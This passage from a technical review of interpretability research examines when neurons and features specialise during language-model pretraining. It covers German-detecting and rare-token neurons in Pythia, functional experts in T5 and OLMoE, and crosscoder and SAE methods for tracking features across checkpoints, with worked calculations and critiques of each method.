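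The overlap between early and late sets fits the scaffold hypothesis, but it would also occur if the strongest neurons simply grew stronger without depending on the others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could restart a Pythia-410M run from step 2,000 and hold the neurons that later drop out of the k50 set at their average values. If the same small circuit formed anyway, those neurons were not a necessary scaffold. The hypothesis would gain support if the circuit formed much later or not at all, provided that doing the same to equally influential neurons unrelated to agreement did not have the same effect.

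All the evidence for this kind of shrinking comes from English subject-verb agreement, so the same experiments would be worth repeating on other constructions and languages. English marks number on only a few verb forms. In a language where verbs also agree in person or gender, a circuit might need more neurons or might not shrink in the same way.

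## Do neurons with other functions follow the same timetable?

Neurons with other functions develop on different timetables. In a small Pythia model, neurons that distinguish German from English text appear early in training, and most of them soon lose that ability. Neurons with an unusually large influence on rare words gain that influence gradually, and the effect is clearest late in training. Neurons that specialise in subjects such as mathematics or medicine are present by the first checkpoints available, but which neurons specialise keeps changing. Some of these differences come from how the neurons were tested, because a neuron can respond to something long before the model relies on that neuron.

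### Functional experts in T5

Some of the earliest evidence on timing comes from *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which followed two Google models through training. They were T5, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text, and Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts version of T5. In a mixture-of-experts model, an MLP block consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. The Switch Transformer in this study has 16 experts per block and sends each token to one.

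Ordinary T5 has no experts, so the researchers sorted the neurons of each MLP block into 16 groups of related neurons, which doesn't change what the model computes. They then scored every neuron in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, on 576 abilities. Of these, 529 involve telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involve recognising true facts of a certain kind, and 8 come from standard language tasks.

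A neuron's score is its average precision. To calculate it, the researchers sort the texts by the neuron's highest activation in each, from highest to lowest. For each text that has the property in question, they calculate the share of texts up to and including that one that have it, then average these shares. For example, if only the first and third of four sorted texts have the property, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. They repeat this with the signs of the activations reversed and keep the higher score, so scores run from about 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). An expert's score is the average of its neurons' scores.

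Functional experts are identified by taking the top 1 per cent of neurons for each ability and counting how many are in each expert. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in 16 experts. Each ability has 32 top neurons, an average of 2 per expert, so across the 39 kinds of fact an expert should contain about 78. An expert that contains 200 has about 2.6 times as many as expected. An expert counts as functional if a count as high as its own would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

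The calculation wrongly assumes that the top neurons for different abilities are independent. Some neurons rank high for many abilities at once, so even random groups often pass. The table gives the share of groups that passed in a fully trained T5.

| Abilities | T5's groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 34% | 25% |
| Facts | 21% | 6% |
| Language tasks | 12% | 0.7% |

The evidence for functional experts is therefore much stronger for facts and tasks than for word senses. T5 also relies on some of these groups, since adding noise to the roughly 3 per cent of experts with the best task scores reduced its accuracy to about chance.

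Zhang and colleagues trained both models for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5,000. The share of functional experts rose quickly and then stayed fairly level, though in Switch Transformer it fluctuated around step 20,000 and took longer to settle. For T5, they applied the groups from the last checkpoint to all earlier ones, so they could have missed neurons that belonged together early in training and later separated. Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem because its experts are part of the architecture from the start.

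### Stable groups of unstable neurons

A steady share of functional experts doesn't show whether the same experts and neurons remain the best at each ability. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the neurons at two checkpoints. Here is an invented example with five neurons:

| Neuron | First score | First rank | Second score | Second rank |
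|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 2 |
| B | 0.80 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | 3 | 0.72 | 3 |
| D | 0.65 | 4 | 0.61 | 5 |
| E | 0.60 | 5 | 0.66 | 4 |

With n neurons and d as the change in a neuron's rank,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four neurons each move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders −1, and unrelated orders about 0.

If A and B are in one expert, C is in a second, and D and E are in a third, the experts' average scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.625 at the first checkpoint and 0.865, 0.72 and 0.635 at the second. The experts stay in the same order, so their rank correlation between the two checkpoints is 1, even though four of the five neurons changed rank.

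The real models behaved similarly. Correlations between neighbouring checkpoints reached 0.9 for experts after about 15 per cent of training, or 30,000 steps. Neurons stabilised only after about 75 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training works from coarse to fine, first settling the groups and then the functions of single neurons.

Averaging can't explain the whole difference. It cancels out many of the changes within a group, so it could produce the same pattern. But when the researchers repeated the measurement with random groups of neurons, those groups stabilised more slowly than the real experts.

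A rank correlation over all neurons is barely affected by the few best ones. It would still be about 0.96 if the top 1 per cent swapped places with randomly chosen neurons and all the others stayed put, but only about 0.03 if the top 1 per cent kept their places and all the others were shuffled. The late stabilisation may therefore mostly involve neurons that aren't much good at the ability being tested. Comparing the top 1 per cent directly between checkpoints, as Yao and colleagues did for agreement neurons, would settle this.

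Small changes also add up. If the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.9 and each change is independent of the last, the correlation between checkpoints ten intervals apart is about 0.35.

Some of the organisation in Switch Transformer was temporary. Zhang and colleagues checked whether abilities that involve similar words depend on the same experts. In the lowest layer with experts, this pattern appeared quickly and lasted. In three higher layers, it peaked at about the same time and then gradually disappeared, perhaps because those layers had begun to represent more abstract features.

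### A neuron that detects German

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of lost specialisation. In Pythia 70M, one of the smallest Pythia models, neuron 669 of layer 3 is active on German text.

They tested whether a neuron's activation alone could separate German from English, using a simple classifier with a threshold, and scored the result with

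F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of cases the classifier labels German that are German, and R is the share of German cases that it finds. Half of the test data is German, so labelling everything German gives an F1 of 0.67, which is a better baseline than zero. The model's reliance on the neuron was measured by how much the loss rose when the neuron's activation was fixed at its average for English text.

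The paper gives the timing in checkpoint numbers. If these count all 154 Pythia checkpoints in order, starting from 0, they correspond to the following steps:

| Checkpoint | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | The model learns to predict many German phrases, and German-detecting neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | Neuron 669 reaches an F1 of 0.90 |
| 15 | 5,000 | Most other German-detecting neurons have lost much of their accuracy |
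| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | Neuron 669 reaches an F1 of 0.97 |
| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

The conversion is an inference, but it fits the paper's remark that the changes around checkpoint 10 coincide with the learning-rate warm-up, which ends at step 1,430. If the numbers counted only the checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, checkpoint 10 would come long after the warm-up.

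The model's predictions of both English and German improved sharply in the same period. Quirke and colleagues caution that the warm-up may have caused this, which would make the sudden transition partly a result of the optimiser's settings. The early changes in subject-verb agreement that Michaelov and Arnett found also occurred during the warm-up. Retraining the model with a shorter or longer warm-up would show whether the timing of the transition depends on it.

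### From detecting German to using it

The neuron already identified German well at checkpoint 13, but ablation showed that its effect on the loss was still small at checkpoint 20 and kept growing for most of training.

Neuron 669 influences predictions partly by directly raising the probability of common German tokens. The rest of its influence passes through later layers, which contain detectors for German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) and continue them only if neuron 669 is active. Quirke and colleagues describe these detectors as late-layer neurons, but also note that the detectors don't correspond to single neurons. To separate the direct and indirect effects, they ablated neuron 669 while holding the later layers' outputs at their original values, and then did the reverse.

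The model learned the trigrams at around checkpoint 10, but ablating neuron 669 had a negligible effect on them before checkpoint 30. By the end of training, the ablation more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. The model thus first learned to detect German and to continue German phrases separately, then slowly connected the two. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, one that forms from existing parts. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B developed similarly, with a different attention head gradually taking over the signal from neurons that already detected plurals.

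The researchers picked the 189 trigrams because they depend strongly on neuron 669, so some rise in dependence was expected. As with the Wasserstein neurons, the timing of the rise is more informative than the rise itself. This selection bias doesn't affect the measurement of the neuron's growing effect on German text in general.

It isn't clear why the circuit forms, since the model's predictions of the trigrams hardly improved as it did. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that it prevents mistakes. A model has to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons, so a detector for a German phrase may also respond weakly to unrelated English text. Requiring neuron 669 to be active would suppress these responses. If this is right, ablating the connection should harm predictions mainly on text that partly resembles a German phrase.

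### Neurons that lose their specialisation

At some point in training, 229 of the model's 12,288 MLP neurons (nearly 2 per cent) had an F1 of at least 0.85. Most became accurate at around checkpoint 10 and had lost much of that accuracy by checkpoint 15. Researchers who chose neurons only at the final checkpoint would have missed them. Quirke and colleagues compare them to neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of image early in training and later stop.

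The scores came from 4,000 test examples, so chance variation in the test can't explain such a large group. But ablating most of these neurons had no noticeable effect, even when they were accurate, so the model may not have been using the responses they lost. The neurons might also have compensated for each other, since the researchers ablated them one at a time. Ablating all of them together at checkpoint 10 would test this.

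As with the Wasserstein neurons, changes in the layers below may have caused this one. If those layers' output at first mainly separated German from English and later represented finer distinctions, most of these neurons could have begun responding to other features.

These results come from one training run of one small model. Repeating the measurements on the other 70-million-parameter runs in PolyPythias would show whether the short-lived German neurons are typical.

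### Neurons for rare words

The neurons with the most influence on rare words, which Liu and colleagues studied in 2025, seem to develop much later. To measure a neuron's influence, Liu and colleagues fix its activation at its average and calculate

Δloss = average over rare tokens of |loss after ablation − ordinary loss|

The absolute value means that a neuron counts as influential whether it raises or lowers the probability of rare tokens. The test text contained 25,088 tokens from a collection of web pages, and the researchers kept correctly spelled words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary.

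They then ranked the neurons of the last MLP block by influence. In Pythia-410M the ranking has three parts. About 87 per cent of the neurons have almost no influence. Above them, about 11 per cent follow a power law:

log Δloss ≈ −κ log(rank) + β

If κ is 1, for example, the neuron ranked 100th has a tenth of the influence of the one ranked 10th. The remaining 1.7 per cent, about 70 neurons, have more influence than the power law predicts. Liu and colleagues call this group the plateau and its members rare-token neurons.

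They date the plateau by subtracting the power law's prediction from the observed log Δloss to get an excess. An excess of 0.5 means a neuron has about 1.65 times the predicted influence. If every neuron's influence doubled, β would rise and the excess would stay the same, so a general increase in influence can't produce a plateau. Early in training, the excess was close to zero. It later appeared in roughly the top 4 neurons, and by late training in roughly the top 20.

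The researchers seem to have ranked the neurons afresh at each checkpoint, so the top places could have changed hands many times.

Follow-up studies report somewhat different plateau sizes. In *Distributed Specialization*, the plateau contains about 1 per cent of neurons, and the ranking for common tokens has no plateau. That study defined rare tokens as the least frequent 15 per cent and excluded the very rarest because they behaved erratically. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found a plateau of only 15 to 20 neurons.

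Liu also tested whether the plateau neurons form separate groups, with activations more strongly correlated within a group than between groups. In Pythia-410M and the largest GPT-2, they were no more clustered than random neurons. No attention head seemed to be specific to them either. In Pythia-410M, ablating the most important head reduced their activation by 7.8 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for a random head. These results contrast with the functional experts in T5, though that study looked for concentration in predefined groups and across many layers.

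### How strong is the link to heavy-tailed weights?

Liu and colleagues also connect the emergence of rare-token neurons to a theory about the weights of trained networks. They compute the matrix of dot products between the weight vectors of a group of neurons and examine its eigenvalues, which show how strongly the weights concentrate in particular directions. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the eigenvalue distribution has a heavy tail. An exponent, α, measures how heavy the tail is, with lower values for heavier tails. The theory usually treats values below 2 as a sign of specialisation.

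| Model | Neurons that raise rare tokens | Neurons that lower them | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 4.30 | 3.97 | 6.37 |
| Pythia 410M | 3.80 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.12 | 1.57 | 6.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.30 | 1.84 | 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.01 | 1.68 | 9.33 |

Rare-token neurons have a lower α than random ones in all five models, but only three of the ten groups fall below 2, and none of those is in Pythia. The difference appears after an initial phase of training and then persists.

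This shows that heavy tails and influence on rare tokens occur together, but not that heavy tails give neurons their influence, and Liu and colleagues say the relationship needs further study. Similar weight vectors could account for part of the low α. In Pythia 410M, the average cosine between the weight vectors of neurons that lower rare tokens is 0.133, against 0.054 for random neurons. Among 50 vectors of equal length, an average cosine of 0.133 makes the largest eigenvalue at least 7.5 times the average one. A control group with equally similar weights but no special influence on rare tokens would help separate the two properties.

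### Experts and neurons in newer models

The 2023 study of T5 found a difference in stability between experts and neurons, which also appears in much larger training runs. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model trained on about 5 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as T5 in the earlier study. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, and the router sends every token to 8 of those experts. The study also covers the pretraining of OpenMoE, another open model.

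Zhou and colleagues measure how much a neuron contributes to the layer's output on text from a given domain, such as mathematics, medicine, code or Chinese:

importance = ‖w_down‖ × √( Σ (p a)² )

Here a is the neuron's output for a token, p is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, and w_down is the vector the neuron adds to the layer's output. Suppose a neuron's output is 2 for a token with a routing weight of 0.3, and 1 for a token with a routing weight of 0.8. If w_down has a length of 1.5, the neuron's importance is 1.5 × √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.5. An expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' importances.

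The table gives rank correlations during pretraining.

| Model | Compared checkpoints | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | neighbouring (median) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OLMoE | first and last (mean) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| OpenMoE | neighbouring (median) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| OpenMoE | first and last (mean) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The order of the neurons changes more than that of the experts between neighbouring checkpoints, but the experts also change a great deal over the whole run. Their "early stabilisation" is therefore better understood as slow change than as a final arrangement.

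Changes in routing could explain why the neurons change rank, because a neuron's importance depends on how often the router chooses its expert. To test this, Zhou and colleagues selected 240 cases in OLMoE in which the neurons' ranking changed clearly although no more than 5 per cent of the routing had shifted. In 209 of them, both conditions also held on new text. Neurons can therefore change rank within experts that receive nearly the same share of tokens. This doesn't fully exclude the averaging effect, since a sum over 1,024 neurons should be steadier than any one of them. The random groups that Zhang and colleagues used would be a useful control.

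### Constant specialisation, changing members

Neurons can change order without becoming less specialised. At each checkpoint, Zhou and colleagues selected the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons for each domain and compared selections made using different texts. In OLMoE's first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, two selections for the same domain shared 71 per cent of their neurons, while selections for different domains shared 21 per cent. Random selections would share about 6 per cent.

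The difference between 71 and 21 per cent stayed at 48 to 50 percentage points for the rest of pretraining, so the degree of specialisation had settled by the first checkpoint. Its distribution among the neurons had not, and their overall ranking still changed greatly. It is unknown when the specialisation first appeared, because the first checkpoint was taken at 20 billion tokens, which is only 0.4 per cent of OLMoE's training but corresponds to almost 10,000 steps in Pythia.

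The researchers also followed models through post-training, in which developers adapt a pretrained model to answer questions and follow instructions. For OLMoE and Instella, a third open model, the median correlation between neighbouring stages was above 0.99 for both neurons and experts. The correlation for neurons was lower in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. It was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, and the Instella figure is about as low as the correlation between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints in OpenMoE. Later stages, which train the model on preferences between answers or on reasoning, left both rankings almost unchanged.

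Post-training therefore preserves most of the order, though fine-tuning can disturb it noticeably. The comparison with pretraining is uneven because neighbouring pretraining checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average in both OLMoE and OpenMoE, while post-training stages differ in purpose as well as length.

### How comparable are the timetables?

| Neurons | First clear sign | Later development |
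|---|---|---|
| German text (Pythia 70M) | probably around step 512, or 1 billion tokens | most lose their accuracy; neuron 669 gains influence |
| Word senses, facts and tasks (T5) | functional experts appear early | experts settle first, neurons much later |
| Subject domains (OLMoE) | by 20 billion tokens | specialisation stays constant; neurons change rank |
| Rare words (Pythia and GPT-2) | gradual, clearest late in training | the group with excess influence grows |

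The comparison looks different in tokens than in percentages of training. If all input sequences had the maximum length, T5's experts settled after about 8 billion tokens and its neurons after about 39 billion. Those amounts are roughly 3 and 13 per cent of Pythia's training, so what counts as late for a neuron in T5 would be fairly early in Pythia.

The rank correlations compare neighbouring checkpoints, and the intervals between these differ even more, from at most 1.3 billion tokens in T5 to around 150 billion in OLMoE. A correlation of 0.9 therefore means much faster change per token in T5. The scores also differ, because one measures how much a neuron contributes on mathematical text and the other measures how well its output distinguishes that text from other text. A neuron can score high on either one and low on the other.

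The contrast between early German neurons and late rare-word neurons has a similar weakness, because the German neurons are dated by their response to text and the rare-word neurons by their influence on the model's predictions. Neuron 669's influence on predictions of German text also developed late. Influence can develop sooner, though. At step 2,000, ablation already reveals a group of neurons behind subject-verb agreement, although it is still large and later shrinks.

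Frequency may explain part of the remaining difference, since models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. To test this, researchers could measure influence on words of several frequencies in the same Pythia run, using the same neurons at every checkpoint. If the rise came steadily later for rarer words, frequency would be a better explanation than a special mechanism for rare words.

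## Does the timing change if features are followed instead of neurons?

A feature is a direction in a model's activations, and many neurons can contribute to it. In the Pythia models, most of the features that training produces begin to form around step 1,000, and more complex ones tend to form later. This timing is compatible with that of specialised neurons. Features and specialised neurons may differ more in how long they last than in when they form, because a feature can persist while the neurons that contribute to it change.

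### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

One neuron can serve several functions, for example by responding to both plural nouns and dates. Many neurons can also share one function, and that function can move between neurons during training or end up in different neurons when the random seed changes.

Activation space has one axis for each entry of a layer's activation vector. A neuron corresponds to one of these axes, but a feature can point in any direction. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles, so a model can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at a time.

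Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and every plural noun produces a signal of strength 2. The signal's direction rotates during training, and the later layers adjust so they always read along it.

| Stage | Feature direction | Neuron A | Neuron B | Signal received | Signal received without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
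| Late | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The later layers received the same signal throughout, but a researcher would conclude that specialisation was lost if they followed neuron A, or that it emerged late if they followed neuron B.

Most studies of features examine the residual stream, the running vector passed between layers, and its entries are not MLP neurons. Rotation may be less common among MLP neurons because their activation function favours keeping a signal in single neurons.

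### How researchers find features and match them across checkpoints

To find features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while penalising the total strength of the features, so most entries of f are zero for any given token.

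Two SAEs trained on different checkpoints number their features differently, so researchers can't match features by number. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For each checkpoint c, with activations x_c,

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖W_dec,i^c‖

A feature has the same strength f_i at every checkpoint but a separate direction, W_dec,i^c, at each one. If the feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction vector there towards zero, so the vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. In the example, the rotating feature's vector would change direction but keep the same length, so a crosscoder could correctly treat it as one feature.

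### Most features begin to form around step 1,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features.

Some features already exist in the untrained network. They weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, then gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, though some appear only late in training. This formation could start anywhere between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, during the learning-rate warm-up.

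For Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out features of known types:

| Type of feature | When it responds | When it emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | after a particular token | steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | when a token recurs, which helps to predict what followed it before | mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | in a particular kind of context | mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

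Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the complexity of 100 random features from Pythia-160M on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in timing.

The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens occur. Its predictions came close to the true frequencies of both during this period. This fits how Pythia models start to match the verb to the nearest noun between steps 128 and 512. In a phrase like *near the bikes are*, the noun and verb are adjacent, so the model could learn this pattern from pairs alone.

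Once formed, most features persist in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, which can be present at only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 per cent. The features' directions are less stable. Around step 1,000 most turn nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and afterwards they keep rotating slowly.

### Which features matter for agreement?

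A feature can be present without affecting which verb the model produces. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured features' causal importance as well as their presence. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each, choosing checkpoints where agreement accuracy or the activations changed markedly.

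| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The Pythia figures correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 if each step counts as 2 million tokens. Accuracy on BLiMP's agreement sets rose from about 50 per cent at step 64 to over 90 per cent at step 2,000.

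The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is how much the model's preference for the correct verb falls when the feature's strength is set to zero. With m as the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct one,

IE = m(feature set to zero) − m(unchanged)

Bayazit and colleagues estimated this from gradients rather than removing every feature in turn. They then calculated the share of a feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

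RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE|

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, its shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The formula ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would seem equally important at both.

Here are some of the features from Pythia-1B:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
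| the word piece *-ans* | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun *woman* | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| compound nouns, mainly in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the important features mostly respond to particular tokens. Many of these fade, and features for whole grammatical classes replace them. The checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens share most of their important features, as expected from their similar accuracy, but some features matter at only one of the two. OLMo continued to develop features for more abstract classes up to 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features that respond to several languages replaced features for single languages.

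The late preposition feature may be related to a change in the same model's agreement circuit. By the end of training, the circuit's main attention head took much of its information from the preposition. Researchers could test this link by removing the feature and measuring what information the head still passes on.

Bayazit and colleagues warn that labelling features is partly subjective and that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret. This could exaggerate the shift towards abstract features, since an early feature with no obvious grammatical meaning might still have a grammatical function. Using three checkpoints also gives only a rough estimate of when a feature emerged. One that matters at 4 billion tokens but not at 1 billion could have emerged anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000.

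Ge and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement at more checkpoints in Pythia-160M, using sentences like *The teachers near the desk are*. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase following the noun, such as *near the desk*. Three features for compound subjects and these phrases each had the largest effect at different checkpoints. Features therefore also replace one another, so rotation can't explain all the turnover among neurons.

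### Readable is not the same as sufficient

A concept is readable if a classifier can recover it from the activations. It is functionally sufficient if the model behaves much the same when researchers keep only the parts of the activations that carry it. For example, ten components might all indicate whether a noun is plural, while the later layers use only two of them. A classifier could tell whether the noun is plural from any of the ten, but keeping just those two would be enough for the model to choose the right verb form.

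A feature can be readable from a model's activations before it does much to lower the loss. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams*, the neuron that detects German was accurate long before ablating it did much damage. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that, in models trained on tasks such as graph search, probes could read intermediate results while the loss was still flat or falling slowly, before it dropped sharply.

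*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two properties in seven models, including three Pythia sizes. The researchers split the output of an MLP block into components using four standard matrix decomposition methods rather than SAEs. They gave each component a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to be as small as possible while preserving a chosen target. They then put the reduced output back into the model.

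| What the weights had to preserve | Total weight kept | Drop in accuracy | Variation in the output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the block's output | 73.0% | 0.37 points | 21.5% |
| what a simple translator could read from it | 83.4% | 0.47 points | 27.0% |
| the model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points | 95.9% |

The model's predictions thus needed far less of the output than the translator did. But losing 95.9 per cent of the variation is nearly the same as replacing the output with its average for every token. In 21 per cent of the tests on OLMo, no component kept half its weight. The model may depend little on any one MLP block, because the running vector also carries information past it. Replacing the whole output with its average would show how much the few remaining components contribute.

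Despite its title, the study doesn't date any concepts. Bernas and colleagues state that they neither estimate when sufficiency begins nor follow individual concepts across checkpoints. Their earliest Pythia checkpoint is step 1,000, when many features have already begun to form. The result is still a reason to treat the date a feature becomes readable as a possible lower limit on when the model starts to use it.

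### A model with features built in

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, avoided the need for a dictionary by changing the model itself. After each layer except the last two, their model keeps only the 64 largest entries of its hidden vector, out of 1,024 or 2,048, and sets the rest to zero. This encourages each entry to take on a narrow meaning, so researchers can follow the same numbered entry across checkpoints and layers. (Takahashi and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they are not units of an MLP block.)

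The models trained for 20,000 steps on about 20 billion tokens. In a 24-layer model, dimension 894 came to respond selectively to the token *work*. Up to about step 1,000, or 1 billion tokens, it did so only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. Increasing the dimension's value made the model write more about work.

The timing is hard to interpret because the restriction was phased in over the first 20 per cent of training. At step 1,000, the entries outside the top 64 still had three quarters of their value. The spread to higher layers could therefore reflect the tightening restriction as well as ordinary learning. The evidence also comes from only one dimension, chosen because it was specialised at the end of training.

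In the largest model, the design raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63 and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, from 64 to 33 per cent. Features might develop differently in a model that performs this much worse.

### Could the dictionary create the timing?

Takahashi and colleagues point out that if an SAE has no feature for a concept, either the model may not represent the concept or the SAE may have missed it. SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds can also learn different features. SAEs find features even in untrained networks, so finding one is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

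Another problem with crosscoders is that a feature must have the same strength at every checkpoint where it exists. Suppose a model has a feature for *students* and *teachers* that gradually extends to all plural nouns for people. No single pattern of strengths fits both stages, so the crosscoder may learn two features. One would seem to vanish and the other to emerge, even though the model had only broadened an existing feature.

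Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should rarely split a feature like this, because doing so wastes space in the dictionary. They did find some cases among very active features. They also made two checks:

- They trained linear classifiers at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the feature's direction vector, so the length is a good measure of how readable the feature is. The crosscoder supplied the labels, though, so this doesn't test whether it chose the right features.
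- They trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint. The crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well, which makes it less likely that sharing a dictionary loses much information. This comparison doesn't test the dates of individual features.

A more independent check is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features have life history. And we should care*, using seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features whose strengths correlated at 0.5 or higher across 20,000 token positions. They then selected about 50 lasting features per model that had a stable match in at least four of the six checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. In the smaller model, 73 per cent of these features were present by step 1,000, compared with 59 per cent in the larger one.

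The definition favours early features, since one that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three of the six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times as fast per step in the first 1 per cent of training as afterwards. But the first interval covers 1,000 steps, while the other five average 28,400. If errors in matching features produced the same number of apparent changes in every interval, the rate per step would be 28 times as high in the first interval as in the others.

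Most of the crosscoder's features persisted, whereas separate SAEs showed much more turnover. In Pythia-160M, only 43 per cent of the quarter of features that responded most broadly at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. Matching errors could account for much of this turnover. If each of the five later matches had an 80 per cent chance of success, only 33 per cent of features would appear to survive even if the model never lost any. A crosscoder has the opposite bias, because its shared strengths favour continuity.

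The methods do agree that directions settle late. For the lasting features that Stecher and colleagues selected, the pattern of activity at step 1,000 already resembled the final one, but the directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Restoring the step-1,000 directions in the finished Pythia-160M did about as much damage as removing the features. The early directions may still have worked well at the time. In the two-neuron example, restoring the direction (1, 0) late in training would also reduce the signal to zero, because the later layers now read along (0, 1).

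### Are the timings compatible?

Features and neurons give compatible dates for the start of specialisation. Most features that emerge in the middle layers start to appear around step 1,000. The Wasserstein neurons of Pythia 1.4B stand out by step 5,000, and ablation reveals a large group of agreement neurons by step 2,000. These dates come from different models and measures, so they can't show whether features form before the neurons that carry them.

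In the lowest layers, a feature for a single token may be present long before a specialised neuron. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M already exist before training. Yet the neurons in the second MLP block of Pythia 1.4B begin with nearly Gaussian pre-activations. Both can be true because random weights give each token its own direction without aligning any neuron with it.

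After the start of training, a neuron can lose its role while the feature it carried survives. The Pythia-410M run with seed 3 would be a good test case because it replaced all of its leading agreement neurons but could still handle agreement. Researchers could train a crosscoder on checkpoints from before and after the replacement. If the same plural feature remained active throughout, the new neurons would have taken over an existing signal. If a different feature appeared, the model would have changed how it represents number as well as which neurons it uses.
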